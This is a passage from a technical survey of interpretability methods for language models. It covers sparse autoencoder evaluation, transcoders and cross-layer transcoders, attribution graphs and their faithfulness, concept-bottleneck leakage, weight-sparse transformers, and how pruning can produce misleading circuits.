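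These results undermine the usual way of comparing SAE designs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and favor the design with lower error at the same L0. In the synthetic data, the correct dictionary has higher error than the trained one at every tested L0 below 11. A researcher who invented a method for finding the true concepts might therefore reject it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that such plots are "not a sound method of evaluating SAEs".

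The same two researchers found a similar pattern in a larger test, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which used 16,384 overlapping concepts in 768 dimensions. Some concepts were correlated, and some were arranged in hierarchies. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the concepts best despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to fit the remaining error, reconstructed the activations well without learning the true concepts. No design recovered the concepts perfectly, but the SAEs had only 4,096 features, so the test doesn't show what a wide enough dictionary could do.

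Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. *Sparse but Wrong* estimates it from how similar the features' directions are, since features that mix in the same concepts should point in more similar directions. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the estimate is about 200 to 250, while most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. SAEs with an L0 near this estimate also did best at recognising concepts in a benchmark of more than 100 tasks.

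The estimate is rough. In another layer, the similarity barely changed over a wide range of L0. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to be active too often and others not often enough. But if the true figure is around 200, researchers who choose an L0 of 50 to make explanations shorter may also make individual features harder to describe. Two properties people mean by "describable", being rarely active and responding to one concept, would then conflict.

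### The theory's test of nine metrics

Mencattini and colleagues also used their theory to judge nine SAEBench metrics on published SAEs for a Gemma model. They compared every pair in which one SAE had a tighter budget, meaning that neither its L0 nor its error was higher than the other's and at least one was lower. They expect the SAE with the tighter budget to be more polysemantic, so they counted a violation when a metric rated it as less polysemantic. A good metric should have a violation rate of 0, and guessing would give 0.5. They also calculated a rank correlation across all the SAEs, which should be close to +1 for a good metric.

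The autointerp score, which measures how well a language model can use a feature's label to predict its activity, agreed least with the theory. It had a violation rate of 0.89 and a rank correlation of −0.68 on TopK SAEs, and 0.99 and −0.63 on ReLU SAEs. Only two metrics agreed with the theory even weakly on TopK SAEs. The first tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept, and had a violation rate of 0.35. The second measures how often a concept splits into several features, and had a violation rate of 0.44. On ReLU SAEs, only the splitting metric had a violation rate below 0.5.

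The theorem concerns the best dictionary possible within each budget, so it does not justify this test, which compares any two dictionaries that researchers have trained. Suppose one SAE has an L0 of 50, an error of 0.20 and a true polysemanticity of 0.1. Another has an L0 of 60, an error of 0.30 and a true polysemanticity of 0.3, perhaps because its dictionary is smaller. The first is better on all three measures. This is consistent with the theorem, since the first SAE also fits within the second one's looser budget. But the test would count the pair as a violation even if the metric measured polysemanticity perfectly.

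Such pairs may be common in this data. The SAEs came from Karvonen and colleagues, who found that larger dictionaries generally had both better reconstructions and better labels. A metric that correctly registered this improvement would have a high violation rate. The 0.89 could therefore partly reflect real differences in quality, and it is weak evidence about whether autointerp measures polysemanticity.

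Chanin's audit gives a better reason for caution because it doesn't depend on the theorem. The metrics broadly agreed on how to rank four very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was only 0.08 for four similar Matryoshka SAEs. A researcher choosing between two versions of the same design could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which is more interpretable, depending on the metric.

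## Sparse replacements that compute by a different route

SAE features describe what an activation contains at one point in a network. To explain a computation, researchers also need to know how the features at one layer produce those at the next. This is hard to trace with SAEs because a typical feature involves many MLP neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so its effect on a later feature depends on what else is active. In 2024, researchers began training sparse dictionaries to compute the MLP's output from its input. This made computations much easier to trace, but an explanation could now reproduce a layer's output and still be wrong about how the layer computed it.

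### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Each feature adds a fixed direction to the output, so its direct effect on a later feature is easy to calculate. If a feature has strength 2 and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the later feature's encoder weights, it adds 1 to that feature's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

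Chris Olah of Anthropic later wrote that he had underappreciated how radical the change from SAEs to transcoders was. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) explains that an SAE with monosemantic features is a valid account of what the activations contain, even if it is an awkward basis for understanding the computation. A transcoder can have monosemantic features and a tiny error and still use a different method from the MLP it replaces.

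Training a dictionary to imitate the computation can also bring it closer to the network's own parts. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time, so each MLP output is a sum of eight known directions, which a good dictionary should find. On average, the closest transcoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true one, compared with 0.465 for an SAE trained on the same outputs. A similarity of 0.709 is still an angle of about 45 degrees, even though both dictionaries had the correct size and L0, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

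### Features that write to several layers

The residual stream often grows as it passes through a network, so a model has to keep amplifying old information to stop newer information from drowning it out. Transcoders trained separately for each layer may then need a copy of the same feature in layer after layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoided this with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $z^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features at layer $\ell'$, the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ is

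$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced them all to features in the first layer.

This is much easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it changes the causal structure. The per-layer transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two concepts reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT shows none of this. If the model works the way the per-layer transcoders suggest, they write, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't follow the model's intermediate steps.

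### Attribution graphs

Replacing every MLP's output with the CLT's reconstruction gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer research model, using a CLT with 10 million features. They used only test prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of them. The average reconstruction error was 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 features active per token.

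A replacement model whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for studying a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. Barez and colleagues describe this version as keeping the original's attention patterns and normalisation statistics (which rescale the residual stream) and adding a correction for the CLT's error at each layer. Its activations and outputs then match the original's exactly on that prompt.

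The exact match is not evidence of faithfulness because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the corrections make up for anything the transcoders miss. Suppose an MLP's output is 10 in some direction. The total will be 10 whether the CLT predicts 7 and the correction adds 3, or the CLT has no features and the correction adds all 10.

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model arrives at its output. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the likely next tokens. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

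$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $z_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that one unit of $s$ adds to the input of $t$. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote naming a sport. Another leads from the name to features about basketball. Suppressing the "sport" or "Michael Jordan" features made the answer "basketball" much less likely but had a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the paths run in parallel. A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it, typically removing about 90% of the nodes and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

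Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so an explanation that reaches one stops there. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output the graph can trace back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In two graphs that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. Completeness, a more lenient score that gives partial credit for each step, was 0.80 and 0.78. In one jailbreak attempt written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

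The graphs also treat attention patterns as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose 1945 from a list of possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model copying the letter of the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct.

### Testing the replacement's mechanism

Error nodes show where an explanation has gaps, but nothing in the graph marks a step that the substitute model takes and the original doesn't. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such a graph explains the substitute first, and the original only if the substitute is faithful to it.

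Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely their replacement model matches the original model's computation by changing features and comparing the effects. Across 20 prompts, their attribution graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made matching changes in the original and the local replacement model, the two models' responses one layer after the change had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Replacement models with larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but responded to changes slightly less faithfully.

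Some successful interventions are weak evidence because the method almost guarantees their first effect. If feature A writes in a direction that feature B reads, suppressing A will nearly always reduce B. The test is informative only about later effects, such as whether B then affects a third feature, C. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate only at a coarse level.

### A transcoder that memorises one data point

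Olah built a toy example to show how a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism. The network receives a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For an input of −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Each number in the training data was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned the network's own neurons almost exactly.

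Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated point $p$ had ones in its first three positions and zeros everywhere else. The network treats $p$ like any other input, but the transcoder learned a feature that activates on $p$ and writes $p$ to the output:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(g\, p^{\top}x - b)$$

The constants $g$ and $b$ set how selective the feature is. The ordinary features for the first three numbers also shifted to become inactive on $p$. Someone studying this transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised $p$.

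The false feature forms only when there is both repetition and sparsity pressure. Processing $p$ the way the network does takes three active features, while the memorised version takes one. If each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss and $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data, memorisation lowers the average loss per input by $2\lambda r$. This reduction is zero if there is no sparsity penalty and close to zero if $p$ hardly ever occurs. This fits Olah's experiments, in which the product of repetition and sparsity pressure controlled whether such features formed.

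Language models probably memorise some passages, so a transcoder should have features for them. But a memorisation feature looks the same whether the model has memorised the text or only the transcoder has.

### Matching the Jacobian

A slight change to the input reveals the false feature. Suppose its strength is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and no other feature is active near $p$. At $p$, the network and the transcoder both return (1, 1, 1) for the first three numbers. If the third input drops to 0.8, the network returns (1, 1, 0.8), but the transcoder returns (0.8, 0.8, 0.8).

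A Jacobian is a table of these sensitivities, with an entry for how fast each output changes as each input changes. For the first three numbers at $p$, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah added a penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences between the entries, which is 6 in this example:

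$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

Calculating whole Jacobians would take too much compute for a large model, but multiplying both Jacobians by the same random vector and comparing the results gives an estimate of how much they differ with much less compute. With the penalty, the memorisation feature disappeared, although the features for the three numbers remained slightly distorted.

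Olah presents this as a preliminary result and points out two problems. A transcoder can reduce the penalty by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but still change the Jacobian. A perfect match also may not be desirable if the model uses superposition. When a concept is spread over ten neurons, those neurons also respond to small changes related to other concepts, and a transcoder that copied all these responses would be modelling interference.

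In real models the match is far from perfect. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B and its transcoder. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely matched a single neuron, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. Sparsity accounts for some of the mismatch. Each active feature responds to one input direction, so a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while the MLP may respond to many more. Given Olah's point about interference, a similarity of 0.3 also doesn't mean that the transcoder is 30% faithful.

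### A lookup table in place of two steps

Olah expects the divergence to be limited because each transcoder has to predict the model's true state after a single step. Similarly, two sorting programs that always had the same memory contents after every step would probably have to be the same program.

This protection is weaker for a CLT. It also has to match every layer's output, but its early features can write directly to later layers, so it can produce the right state at each layer without calculating each state from the previous one. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this with a two-layer network whose weights they set by hand. It calculates (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false and XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

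$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

The second layer combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. When both XORs are true, two of the four neurons are 1, so $i = 1$. When only one XOR is true, $i = 0$.

There are 16 possible inputs, and the answer is true for four of them. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly by using eight first-layer features as a lookup table, without activating any second-layer features. Four of the eight each recognised one true case and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values. Per-layer transcoders for the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but their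 second-layer features read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the network does.

An intervention would reveal the difference, as with the two ways of multiplying. Suppose a and c are true while b and d are false, so that $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. If a researcher sets $e$ to zero, the network's answer changes to $i = \text{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$. According to the CLT's circuit, $i$ should stay at 1 because it comes directly from the original inputs.

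With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the network would need 20 first-layer neurons and one second-layer neuron, but the shortcut would need a table that recognises 1,024 true cases. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may not be feasible in higher dimensions.

### Why the shortcut is cheap

Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty makes it cheap for a feature to write to extra layers. For each layer it is

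$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\left(c\, \lVert d_i \rVert\, z_i\right)$$

where $z_i$ is a feature's strength, $d_i$ joins all of its decoder vectors into one long vector, $c$ is a constant, and $\tanh$ is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If a feature writes to four layers with vectors of norm 1, their joint norm is $\sqrt{1 + 1 + 1 + 1} = 2$. Four separate features with one vector each would have a total norm of 4. In general, writing to $N$ layers costs about $\sqrt{N}$ instead of $N$, and even less once $\tanh$ starts to level off. A TopK CLT limits only the number of active features, so extra decoder vectors add nothing to its L0.

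The penalty therefore favours an early feature that writes to many layers over a new feature at each step, as long as both reconstruct the activations equally well. This helps when the model is only amplifying something it has already computed, but when a later layer computes something new, the penalty makes the CLT more likely to skip a real step.

### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

If the incentive affects real models, CLT features should be concentrated in early layers. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, also trained jointly, had a similar number at every layer.

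They then made attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B using a public CLT and public per-layer transcoders. Nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the most likely next token came from features in the first two layers. With the per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily through the network. They split the prompts equally among three kinds, but the total number is uncertain because they report 60 in the text of their write-up and 45 in a figure caption.

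Concentration in early layers does not prove that the CLT is unfaithful, because a CLT that correctly merged a chain of Copenhagen features would also move activity to the start of the network. Lange and colleagues recognise that a feature that really persists through ten layers can look identical to one that skips them. The two sets of Gemma transcoders also came from different projects, so differences in training could have contributed.

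Their case study examines the MIT licence, a standard software licence containing the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", where Gemma predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. In the per-layer transcoders, two groups of features appeared to combine to produce this word. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering these features negatively made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

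The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its "sell" features connected mainly to features in the first two layers, and many of those features only identified tokens. Someone using the CLT would conclude that Gemma had memorised the phrase, while the per-layer transcoders suggest that Gemma applies general grammar and adds a small memorised correction.

The steering result favours the per-layer account because it shows that the verb-list direction can affect Gemma's output, but it doesn't show that Gemma uses that direction when it completes the licence. Nobody knows the true circuit, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right and the intermediate step could be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski found another possible problem in two public CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single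 neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They call this result preliminary, and a feature could be faithful without resembling a neuron.

### Making replacements more faithful

Per-layer transcoders can't take this shortcut because their features write only to their own layer. But they can still memorise a repeated data point, and they produce longer graphs with lower replacement scores. They also did not clearly outperform the CLT in Ameisen and colleagues' intervention tests. The directions of their responses were about as faithful as the CLT's, and the sizes were more accurate one layer after a change, but errors in the largest per-layer replacements grew slightly faster in later layers.

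Another option is to change the penalty so that it adds up the norms of a feature's decoder vectors separately. A feature with four decoder vectors of norm 1 would then incur a penalty of 4, the same as four features with one such vector each. Lange and colleagues considered this the most promising remedy but had not trained a CLT with it. In the online discussion of their work, another researcher reported trying it on Qwen 3 and seeing little difference in how active features were spread across layers. Researchers could also let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would prevent the longest shortcuts, but it would split up features that do persist, making the graphs longer. Representing a persistent feature only once is a CLT's most useful property for readers, and here it conflicts with following the model's steps.

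A different kind of replacement may reduce the trade-off within a single layer. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues replaced an MLP with a set of transformations, only a few of which are active at a time. Unlike a transcoder feature, each transformation can respond to many directions at once. In the 18-layer model, the replacements' Jacobians matched the MLP's substantially better than transcoders' did at the same L0, and transcoders seemed to become less faithful as they grew. The researchers found it about as easy to describe when a transformation was active as when a transcoder feature was, but harder to describe what the transformation did. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) reports that a similar design was more accurate than transcoders at the same sparsity and had competitive interpretability scores.

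Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the original MLP instead of replacing it. They trained one SAE on its input and another on its output, and added a penalty on the connections between their features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} \lvert J_{ij} \rvert$$

Here $J_{ij}$ measures how much output feature $i$ changes when input feature $j$ changes, and $k$ is the number of active features in each SAE. With $k = 32$, there are at most 1,024 connections per token. The penalty encourages each output feature to depend on only a few input features, which makes the computation easier to describe.

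In Pythia-410M, a moderate penalty made the connections much sparser while reducing reconstruction quality only slightly. Autointerp scores were similar to those of ordinary SAEs. The connections were also much sparser in trained models than in randomised ones, whereas Heap and colleagues found no such difference in autointerp scores. Jacobians describe only the effects of small changes, but for 97.7% of feature pairs they also accurately predicted the effect of a large change.

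Farnik and colleagues use this penalty to look for features between which the MLP's sensitivities are simple, whereas Olah's penalty makes a transcoder's sensitivities match the MLP's. The real MLP still does the computing, so their method can't substitute a different algorithm for it, but the two SAEs can leave out or distort some of the MLP's inputs and outputs. The method also covers only one MLP at a time, so it can't yet trace a circuit through a whole model as a CLT can.

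## Networks trained so that their own parts are readable

A transcoder can mislead because it is a substitute for the layer that researchers want to explain. Researchers can instead train the language model itself under constraints that make its neurons and weights readable. This leaves no reconstruction error and no substitute that might work differently from the original. But the constraints make the network less capable, because they give it fewer ways to reduce its loss. Explanations can still be unfaithful, because a unit may carry information that its label leaves out, and researchers usually have to cut a small circuit out of the network before they can read it.

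### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage polysemantic neurons by changing the function that an MLP applies to them. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. When each number is multiplied by its share, a concept that uses a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged, while a concept spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training therefore favors giving an important concept its own neuron.

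With SoLU alone, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, removed this penalty. With it, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

The researchers came to believe that adding a LayerNorm after SoLU helped partly by letting superposition back in. Suppose a layer has eight neurons, and a concept sets four of them to 1 and the rest to 0. SoLU reduces each 1 to about 0.18. LayerNorm then turns the list into four 1s and four −1s, the same result as without SoLU. Later layers can still use the spread-out concept, but anyone looking at the neurons before the LayerNorm sees only weak activity.

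The interpretability test was likely to miss this. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron's strongest examples, without knowing which model it came from, and looked for a single rule that explained at least 80% of them. In models of up to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this measure because it covers only strong activations, and SoLU may have moved some of the mixing into weak ones.

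A strict limit on the number of active neurons prevents this. In the Sparse Transformer that Korznikov and colleagues trained, all but eight neurons in each MLP are exactly zero on any token, so a later step has nothing to amplify. On an autointerp test where guessing would score 0.5, its neurons averaged 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss. A dense model with equally wide MLPs scored only 0.667, so most of the gain came from sparsity.

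But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and fitted a formula to their losses:

$$\text{loss} \approx 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

Here $M$ is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream, and $K$ is the number of active neurons. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times wider brings it back down. In these small models, researchers could therefore offset the performance lost to readability by making the model larger.

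### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, one part predicts concepts that people have named in advance, and another part uses those predictions to choose an answer (*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, 2022). A bird classifier might first estimate whether a bird has a yellow beak and webbed feet, then use these estimates to name the species.

The estimates can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Researchers call this leakage and have demonstrated it with a model that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. Suppose its only concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4", and it predicts each perfectly as true or false. The second part of the model then can't distinguish the other eight digits from one another. If all ten digits are equally common, it can classify every 3 and 4 correctly and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 60%.

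The predictions are often probabilities. A 9 looks a little like a 4, so it might get a probability of 0.05 for "is a 4", while a 0 gets 0.001. The second part of the model can use this difference to classify the 9 as odd and the 0 as even. Someone reading the labels would think the model was using evidence about 3s and 4s, when it was using the shapes of other digits.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports leakage even when the concepts had nothing to do with the task and the two parts were trained separately. Adding more random concepts increased the leakage. Leakage can therefore occur even when training doesn't reward the first part for passing on extra information.

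*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes extra information about the answer from extra information about other concepts. Leakage about the answer occurs when

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $C_i$ is the true concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's version of it, $Y$ is the answer, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Training the concepts separately and rounding each prediction to true or false prevents leakage, but in the digit example it also brings accuracy back to 60%. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) questions whether leakage makes a model less interpretable when the named concepts don't cover everything the task requires. In that case, a model without leakage may be too inaccurate to be useful. But good performance is not evidence that the labels are right, since *Clarity* (2026) describes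 models that are accurate and use few concepts, but the wrong ones.

### Weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes small transformers that OpenAI researchers trained on Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. People labeled the units after training.

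After each training update, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began by keeping all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. They also limited activations, usually to the largest quarter at each point in the network. A separate dense table stored how often one token follows another, so the sparse weights didn't have to.

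The sparsity constraint favors networks whose concepts line up with individual numbers in the residual stream, which the researchers call channels. This is because rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to compensate would generally leave the weights no longer sparse.

To measure how readable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. In one, it has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, the right choice depends on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

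For each task, the researchers pruned the model to the smallest circuit they could find with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They removed nodes (neurons and channels) by fixing them at their average values on the training data. An optimiser selected which nodes to keep by balancing the task loss against the number of nodes. The researchers then counted the circuit's edges, the nonzero weights between its nodes.

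The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. In a reverse test, the researchers fixed only each circuit's nodes at their averages and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

When the researchers made a model of a given size sparser, its circuits became smaller but its predictions got worse. When they made the model larger without adding nonzero weights, both improved. Barez and colleagues think that increasing size and sparsity together may produce models that are both capable and readable.

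The obstacle is compute, because sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much to train and run as dense models with the same capability. Current chips are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit that pattern. The researchers think sparse models will probably never be nearly as efficient as dense ones, which would rule out using the method to train a readable frontier model. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which Barez and colleagues still described as a challenge in November 2026.

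### The string-closing circuit

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP read the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double quotes, so it detects that there is a quote. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the quote detector as its key, which determines how much attention each token receives. The query from the last token is nearly constant, so the head attends mostly to the opening quote.
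3. The head copies the value of the other neuron to the last token. A positive value makes the model choose a double quote, and a negative one makes it choose a single quote.

Suppose the query in the attention step is 2, and the key is 3 at the opening quote and 0 at 20 other tokens. The attention each token receives is proportional to $e^{\text{query} \times \text{key}}$, which is about 403 for the quote and 1 for each of the others. The quote therefore receives $403/423$, or 95%, of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, the last token receives +0.95 or −0.95.

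The explanation is slightly simplified, because the query isn't exactly constant. Replacing it with a constant increased the loss on the training data by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 for removing the query. The circuit's parts also have other uses. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this circuit uses 9. Some of the nodes also respond to more than one concept on the wider training data.

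The researchers had stronger evidence for their explanation of another circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute it. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10.

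The full model failed on long nested lists, as predicted. The researchers could also make it end a simple list with two closing brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. The explanation therefore predicted mistakes on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake on long lists, so they may count brackets in a similar way.

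The researchers chose three tasks for close study because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

### Circuits that pruning creates

In February 2026, Jacob Drori replicated the work using models trained on short stories. On two tasks that required choosing a pronoun, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On a third, which required choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. Drori also found that the circuits often worked differently from the full models.

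Drori began with a nonsensical task. He took the beginnings of sentences that would normally continue with "he" or "she" and changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers a probability of over 95%, even though the model had never learned this task. The normal version needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size did partly reflect what the model had learned. But finding a small circuit that performs a task well does not prove that the model contains a mechanism for it.

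Circuits for real tasks could also use a different method from the model's. In the full model, one attention head picked out the name by attending strongly to it. In a pruned version, the same head attended equally to every token but still gave the right answer, because the nodes it copied from were active almost only on names.

Some nodes changed roles after pruning. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned model. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. Labels based on the pruned circuit would therefore have been wrong for these nodes in the full model.

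Drori also tested the circuits on new kinds of prompts. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. The prompts used for pruning always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name's gender. This shortcut fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it could not have been relying on the shortcut alone.

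He pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the two names had the same gender. Others did much better, so pruning the same model with the same settings could lead to opposite conclusions about how it chose pronouns.

LayerNorm was part of the problem, as it had been with SoLU. Pruning removes most of what the nodes add to the residual stream, and the final LayerNorm then scales up the remainder. A few nodes that had little influence in the full model can therefore determine the answer. When Drori kept the LayerNorm at the full model's scale, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

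Drori's circuits may have been less faithful than OpenAI's. OpenAI fixed pruned nodes at their average values, but Drori fixed them at zero because this usually produced smaller circuits. He later thought that using averages might have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes.

He attributed the failures to the pruning method and drew no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising. But OpenAI's 16-fold difference also depends on pruning, because it compares the smallest circuits that pruning could find, which may not be the ones the models use.

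### Random and adversarial ablations

Lucius Bushnaq, who works on parameter decomposition (splitting a network's weights into simpler components), had seen similar failures in his field. He suggested that pruning can remove several important nodes whose effects happen to cancel out.

Suppose a model chooses the right answer whenever a score is positive. Node A adds 1 to the score, node B adds 3, and node C subtracts 3.

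| Nodes removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| B and C | 1 |
| Only B | −2 |
| Only C | 4 |

Removing only B makes the model give the wrong answer, so A is not the whole circuit. Removing B and C together doesn't reveal this, because the score stays the same.

Bushnaq therefore proposed ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or having an adversary search for the most damaging subset. Either method could reveal that B matters in this example. An unrestricted adversary might break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in particular inputs, so Bushnaq's group requires it to choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs.

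*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which applies parameter decomposition to a language model, reports that graphs pruned with random ablations alone often seemed unfaithful, although it doesn't show these results. Its main graphs also had to withstand adversarially chosen ablations.

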